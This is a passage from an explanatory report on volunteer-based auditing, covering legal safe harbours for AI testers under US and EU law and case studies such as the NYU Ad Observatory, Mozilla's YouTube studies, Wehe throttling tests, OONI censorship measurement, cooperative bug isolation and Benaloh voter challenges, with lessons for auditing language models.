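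Lawsuits are a more remote risk. Longpre and colleagues identify two US laws that a company could use against testers: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting around technical protections. The US Copyright Office has since said that section 1201 doesn't apply to several common ways of testing AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. But the Office didn't grant an exemption, so other techniques may still be risky.

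*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that researchers who collected data directly from users have sometimes faced legal threats, and that Facebook shut down the accounts of one such team.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to promise a legal and a technical safe harbour to people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would not sue these testers and would treat their access as authorised. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it wrongly suspended. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, although Meta and Anthropic reserved that power for themselves at the time.

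People who want to misuse a model could claim to be researchers, so the proposal makes protection depend on what a person actually did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Universities or other trusted organisations could also approve researchers in advance. A university laboratory could easily get this approval, but 70 strangers would probably need the coordinator to vouch for them.

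The disclosure rules come from computer security, where a researcher usually keeps a flaw secret for about 90 days so that the company can fix it. This delay makes sense for a new jailbreak, but it would be far too long for a drop in quality, since Anthropic reversed each of the three changes that harmed Claude Code within 34 days. A safe harbour for pooled audits should therefore let people publish ordinary fault rates immediately.

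HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a template for promises to protect good-faith AI research on January 20, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts such research from conflicting terms and promises not to take legal action over it. The promise covers only the company's own systems and research that people report to the company. It doesn't mention account suspensions, so a tester protected from legal action could still lose their account.

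*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a safe harbour should cover both, and that companies can offer one by contract without waiting for a law. Davidson and colleagues would prefer every provider to add a standard research addendum to its terms, with ethical oversight. They compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that they differ so much that one provider may accept a study of several models while another does not.

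### Rights under EU law

EU law gives users several rights that are useful in an audit, but no general right to test a model against the provider's terms.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of their personal data (Article 15) and receive the data they provided in a machine-readable format (Article 20). A contributor can therefore request their chat history from the provider and pass parts of it to an auditor without scraping. Article 20 clearly covers prompts that contain personal data, but it may not cover the model's replies.

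The coordinator then has legal duties too. Data about health or political opinions falls under Article 9 of the GDPR, which generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as research with safeguards. Contributors may later withdraw their consent, so the audit plan should state what happens to their results if they do. Counts linked to a name or account are personal data, but a total is not if nobody can identify a contributor from it. Secure aggregation can therefore reduce the coordinator's legal burden as well as the contributors' risk.

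Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such rules covered language models. Anthropic accepts that the act covers certain features of Claude.ai, but Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. It also gives researchers access to data, not permission to run tests. Where the act applies to an account suspension, the provider generally has to give reasons. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* refer users to a complaint procedure.

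Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the act can complain to a national authority. A pooled audit could supply the evidence. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act, but only if they learned of the violation through their work. The protections could help a provider's engineer or contractor, but not a customer who loses an account after sending 20 test questions.

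The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to a safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The companies set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, so volunteers with ordinary accounts probably can't rely on the promise.

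## Volunteer audits of platforms, networks and elections

A company that objects to a pooled audit can ban its coordinators instead of the volunteers, as Facebook did in 2021 to a team at New York University (NYU). Other volunteers have tested YouTube, internet providers and ordinary software, and cryptographers have designed a way for voters to test voting machines. These projects differ greatly in how much their results can prove, mostly for reasons other than the number of volunteers.

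### Copies of the ads that people saw

The NYU Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook. Common Cause's *Facebook Shutdown of NYU Ad Observatory Project Researchers Undermines Democracy* describes how volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that automatically sent the researchers copies of the ads each volunteer was shown. About 6,500 people had joined by October 2020, roughly a month after the launch.

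The researchers used an extension installed by volunteers to collect Facebook ads and information about whom each one targeted, which Facebook didn't publish in equivalent form. According to The Verge's *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (2021), they found that Facebook left some political ads unlabelled. One such ad is enough to prove this, but the researchers can't tell from the volunteers' data what share of all political ads lack a label, because people who install such an extension aren't typical Facebook users.

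Flux (2021) reports that shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook sent the project's leaders, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, a letter telling them to stop using Ad Observer and take down their results. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts, along with the project's apps, Pages and access to data (Bloomberg, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*, 2021). It cited privacy, saying that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to people's profiles (Rappler, *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*).

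Edelson answered that the tool collected only ads and public information. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had audited the project's privacy and called Facebook's justification "wrong". NYU's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back* recounts that Facebook also said it was complying with the rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the FTC rejected this in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Edelson says the suspension came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish Facebook's motive, because the dispute was already more than nine months old.

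Common Cause, whose members had taken part, said that suspending the researchers effectively shut the project down. A provider could stop a pooled audit of a language model in the same way if everything ran through the coordinator's account.

### YouTube videos that people regretted

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed RegretsReporter, an extension that let them report any YouTube video they wished they hadn't watched. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them (4%) sent 3,362 reports. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. Mozilla could therefore calculate the number of reports per video watched, a rate that ordinary complaints and vaccine reports don't provide.

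Volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 videos that YouTube recommended to them and 9.6 of every 10,000 that they found by searching. The first rate is about 45% higher (Mozilla's summary says 40%). Mozilla also stresses that 71% of the reports were about recommended videos. Unlike the difference in rates, that share shows very little on its own, because YouTube says recommendations drive about 70% of all viewing time.

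Even the rates depend on what people choose to report. People may be more likely to report a video YouTube recommended than one they searched for, because they blame YouTube for the first and themselves for the second. The rates would then differ even if the videos were equally bad. The same problem affects Mozilla's finding that the rate was 60% higher in countries where English isn't the main language (17.5 per 10,000 against 11.0). Mozilla mentions cultural differences in reporting as a possible explanation.

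Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could report anything that bothered them. To find out how serious the reports were, 41 research assistants at the University of Exeter checked about a third of them against YouTube's published rules. They judged that only 12.2% of the videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. At that rate, the assistants would have objected to fewer than two of the 13.9 regrets per 10,000 recommended videos. YouTube estimates that about 17 of every 10,000 views are of videos that break its rules. Mozilla finds it reassuring that its rate is no higher than YouTube's, but the comparison could equally mean that volunteers reported only a small part of what they saw.

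Mozilla also dropped two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, when the next most active had filed 65, which is a sensible precaution against one person dominating the total. It stopped counting a volunteer's viewing 56 days after their last report, or 56 days after installation if they had never sent one. This excludes viewing by people who had forgotten about the extension, but also by people who had seen nothing to regret, so it pushes the rates up.

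In a much stronger follow-up, *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons stop unwanted recommendations. A new version of the extension gave 22,722 volunteers a "Stop Recommending" button. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history" (Popular Science, *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*). In a control group, the button did nothing.

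The researchers then compared the videos people had rejected with the ones YouTube recommended afterwards. They reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos by hand and used a machine learning model to extend those judgements to 568 million recommended videos. Compared with the button that did nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" and "Not interested" prevented 12% and 11%.

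Volunteers in the second study were no more typical of YouTube's users than those in the first, but the signal each person sent was randomly assigned. A difference between the groups therefore can't come from who joined or how easily they take offence. The control group also shows how many unwanted videos would have gone away anyway.

YouTube disputed the standard the report used, not its measurements. It replied that its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers, and that the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work" (quoted in The Independent). If someone rejects one video about war and then sees a different one, they may think the button has failed, while YouTube may think it worked as intended. Randomising the volunteers can't resolve this disagreement about what the button is supposed to do.

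### Testing whether a network slows down video

Tests of internet providers have a clearer standard. A provider that claims to treat all traffic alike should carry a Netflix video as fast as any other data of the same size. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a phone app called Wehe. In about a year, 126,249 people ran 1,045,413 tests.

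The volunteer picks a service and starts the test. The app contains recordings of real traffic from seven services, including YouTube, Netflix and Skype. It plays a recording between the phone and the researchers' own server, and also plays a control version in which each 1 becomes a 0 and each 0 a 1. The control has the same size and timing, but equipment that looks for words identifying Netflix no longer finds them. If the original is slower than the control, the content is probably the reason. The researchers inverted the bits instead of using random ones because random bits sometimes triggered special treatment.

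The app takes at least 100 speed readings from each version. It counts the versions as different only if the readings differ significantly at the 5% level and the average speeds differ by at least 10%. Poor reception can still cause a false alarm, so the app repeats any test that finds a difference and alerts the user only if the second test also finds one. If temporary interference caused a false alarm in one test in 20, it would do so in two independent tests in a row only one time in 400. An earlier design always ran three pairs, but testing every service took 16 minutes and users found that too long.

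To draw conclusions about a provider, Li and colleagues used all the tests of one service on its network instead of these alerts. They pooled the results, including those from tests that had found nothing, and looked for speeds at which many clustered. If a provider caps video at 1.5 megabits per second, many results cluster at that speed, whereas bad reception scatters them. On Sprint's network, YouTube tests clustered near 2 and 10 megabits per second. The control versions also clustered near 10, so that cluster didn't depend on the content, and the cap was the one near 2. The pooled data revealed this cap even though it affected only 4.8% of the YouTube tests in January 2018, probably those of customers on particular plans.

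The analysis covered the 144 providers that enough people had tested. The researchers found caps at 30 of them, in seven countries, and unexplained differences at nine more. The caps applied at night too, although some carriers had said they needed to slow video when their networks were busy. The researchers also bought SIM cards from the four largest US carriers and ran each test ten times in the laboratory. Every cap they found there also appeared in the volunteers' results.

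The laboratory check is more convincing than the p-values. For Skype on Sprint in January 2018, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁹⁴. This can't be taken literally, because the calculation treats the many readings from one phone, all taken over one connection, as separate observations.

A short test can miss a slowdown that starts late. T-Mobile's network carried roughly the first seven megabytes of a Netflix video at up to 20 megabits per second, then cut the speed to 1.5, so a test lasting a few seconds would have found nothing wrong. The Internet Society describes a later tool, WeHeY, which checks whether a slowdown happens inside the user's own provider. It worked for four of five US providers that admit to limiting video, but missed the fifth because that provider also delays the limit. Similarly, a chatbot test that sends only opening questions could miss a fault that begins later in the conversation.

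Sprint denied the finding about Skype, and a spokesperson said in October 2018 that the company "does not single out Skype or any individual content provider in this way". By then, or soon after, the tests had stopped showing a cap on Skype. The researchers couldn't confirm the cap in the laboratory because they had no Sprint SIM card while it was in place, but their tests in January 2019 found that Sprint did slow particular video services. David Choffnes, one of the researchers, had meanwhile taken the early results to the FTC, according to Northeastern University's *New research shows that, post net neutrality, internet providers are slowing down* (2018).

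Publicity affected the number of Wehe tests as much as it affects the number of complaints. One news article brought 77,000 tests in one day. But the publicity could hardly create a false result, because each test included its own control. A person who expects to find throttling can run the app more often but can't make the original recording transfer more slowly than the inverted one.

### Testing whether a website is blocked

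The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) has used volunteers to detect internet censorship since 2012. It counts measurements and networks instead of people, partly because running the software can be risky in some countries. *Defending the public's right to know* (pavel, 2026) reports that OONI had billions of measurements from 245 countries and territories by May 2026.

OONI tests for blocked websites from volunteers' phones and computers. For each site on a list, the volunteer's device looks up the address, connects to it and requests the page, and a control server on an uncensored network does the same. If the two results match, OONI counts the site as accessible. If the device receives a page announcing that the site is blocked, or an address known to be used for censorship, OONI records the block as confirmed. It records any other mismatch only as an "anomaly".

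Anomalies have many innocent causes. The volunteer's connection may have failed briefly, or the website may show different pages to visitors from different countries. Even a confirmed block can mislead. One test run in Australia recorded the BBC's website as blocked because the volunteer's device looked up addresses through a Russian service that censors the BBC.

The control can also cause errors. OONI used to run its control through Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from, but some websites block Tor users. This led to many false alarms, as OONI explained when it replaced the test.

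To distinguish blocking from glitches, OONI looks at many measurements of the same site on the same network over time. One failed connection among many successful ones is probably a glitch, while the same error every time is strong evidence of blocking. OONI has no fixed threshold for how many measurements are enough. Volunteers also tend to run more tests when they notice censorship, so there is the least data from periods without noticeable censorship, which would make the best comparison.

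Anybody can submit measurements to OONI, including false ones. OONI's *Year in Review* for 2025 describes a partial defence, a system of anonymous credentials. It lets a volunteer's software prove, for example, that it has contributed for a long time, without revealing who the volunteer is or linking their activity on different networks. OONI was still adding this system to its software when it published the review. A model audit could use the same idea to give regular contributors more weight without tracking them.

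Litigants have taken these measurements to court. In 2025, journalists, lawyers and digital rights groups in Kenya went to the country's High Court to challenge internet disruptions, and OONI wrote an expert opinion showing that networks had blocked Telegram during the national exams of 2023 and 2024. Lawyers in Tanzania then asked for similar evidence about X. But documentation alone doesn't stop a government. OONI's reports for 2025 also include one on a block of Telegram in Kenya during protests and another entitled "Tanzania blocked Twitter/X, again". None of the companies or governments in these cases backed down as quickly as Instacart did over its price tests.

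### Finding the cause of a fault from many partial records

Cooperative bug isolation tries to locate the cause of a fault as well as detect it. *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) aims to do this with data from everyone who runs a program. Each copy checks a random sample of simple conditions, such as whether a number is negative, because recording everything would make the program far too slow. When only one in 100 checks is made, users rarely notice any slowdown. A single record gives little evidence of what went wrong, but thousands of them together cover the whole program.

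The software sends a record after every run, including successful ones. Ordinary crash reports cover only failed runs, which makes it hard to tell whether something odd in a crash also happens in successful runs.

Liblit, Naik and colleagues, in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, give each condition P a score. Let F(P) be the number of failed runs in which a check found P to be true, and S(P) the number of successful ones. Then

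Failure(P) = F(P) ÷ (F(P) + S(P))

is the share of those runs that failed. A high value isn't enough to blame P. Suppose that a program finds that some data is missing, sets x to 0, and then crashes when it tries to use the data. The condition "x is 0" is true in every run that gets this far, and all of those runs crash, so its Failure score is 100%. But x has nothing to do with the crash. The researchers therefore subtract the failure rate among all runs that checked the condition, whether it was true or false:

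Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

For "x is 0", both terms are 100%, so the score is zero. The condition "the data is missing" scores well because many runs reach that check and only those with missing data crash there. In one real case, 17.6% of the runs that checked a condition failed, but all 1,585 runs in which it was true failed, so its score was 82.4 points.

A program may have several faults at once, so the method picks the condition that best combines a high score with a large number of failures, sets aside every run in which that condition was true, and repeats the process on the rest. In the music player Rhythmbox, this reduced 857,384 conditions to 15 for a programmer to read. In a trial with nine planted faults, the method found good clues to seven, and the other two never caused a failure.

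Those results come from about 32,000 runs per program that the researchers generated themselves, so they don't show how well the method works with volunteers. Liblit's team also distributed versions of real programs to the public, and by 2006 real users had helped it find a growing list of bugs, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

A similar method might help find faults like the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle. If many users had recorded the release, effort setting and idle time of every session, good or bad, a score of this kind could have pointed to idle time. Users would still have had to report which sessions failed, which is easy after a crash but harder when the program only produces wrong output. One of the nine planted faults was of this second kind, and to detect it the researchers had to run a correct version of the program alongside the faulty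 one.

### Voters who test the machine

An electronic voting machine could show a voter the right candidate and record another. In 2006 the cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed a check that any voter can start. After the voter makes their choices, the machine encrypts the ballot and prints a code that commits it to the encrypted version. The voter decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it only after the code is printed. If they challenge it, the machine must reveal the random number it used for the encryption, and anyone can use that number to check whether the printed code matches the choices. A challenged ballot doesn't count, so the voter starts again.

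The machine has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which ballots voters will challenge. If each voter challenges with probability c, and the machine alters k ballots, the chance that at least one altered ballot is challenged has the same form as the chance of seeing a rare fault:

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If 1% of voters challenge the machine, one that alters 100 ballots has a 63% chance of being challenged on at least one of them, and one that alters 300 has a 95% chance. These chances don't depend on the total number of voters, so a few random testers can protect everybody, as long as the machine can't distinguish them from other voters.

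A challenge helps only if the voter notices the error. If a share d of challengers would notice, c × d replaces c in the formula. With a 1% challenge rate and one challenger in ten noticing, the machine could alter about 3,000 ballots before its chance of being caught reached 95%.

Experiments on simpler checks suggest that d may be low. In her 2007 doctoral thesis at Rice University, Sarah Everett changed people's choices on the final review screen, and more than 60% of them didn't notice. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a realistic polling place with 241 participants and machines that altered one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40% of people looked over the printout and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Spoken reminders to check the ballot helped, especially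 when people carried a list of their choices.

Fraud that switched 0.5% of votes from one candidate to the other would change the margin by one percentage point, but at a reporting rate of 6.6%, only about one voter in 3,000 would report an error. Some voters would report errors even on a machine that worked correctly, because they had touched the wrong name.

Officials couldn't tell these complaints apart. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters*, point out that a voter who finds a wrong name on the printout can't prove which name they selected. Benaloh's check solves part of this problem. If the printed code doesn't match the choices the machine reports having encrypted, anybody can verify the mismatch. But if the machine reports a different choice from the one the voter made, the voter still can't prove the error. Since a challenged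 ballot is never counted, the voter doesn't need to keep it secret and can ask an official to watch from the start.

### What a language model lacks

In the most convincing of these audits, everyone could agree on the right answer before the test began. For example, the recording should travel as fast as its inverted copy, and the code should match the ballot. RegretsReporter had no such standard in 2021, so its results are hard to interpret. Some claims about language models have a right answer, such as whether a cited court case exists, but a request for advice or for an essay has no single right answer.

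A good control is even harder to reproduce in a model audit. Wehe's inverted recording works because a network can carry data without interpreting it. A model has to process the question to answer it, so a tester can't hide the content and still expect the same reply. The usual substitutes are trusted copies and earlier records, but earlier records of a closed model exist only if somebody saved them. OONI has earlier records of many websites because volunteers run its tests whether or not anyone suspects a block.

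The voting machine's commitment has no counterpart in ordinary use of a model, because the provider sees the whole prompt before it answers.

Volunteers can copy Wehe's fixed procedure more easily than the rest of its design. Its users didn't have to choose a recording, judge the result or remember to report it, which is largely why the project could collect a million comparable tests. An app could similarly send a model assigned questions, though probably only through the API, which would leave the chat products untested.
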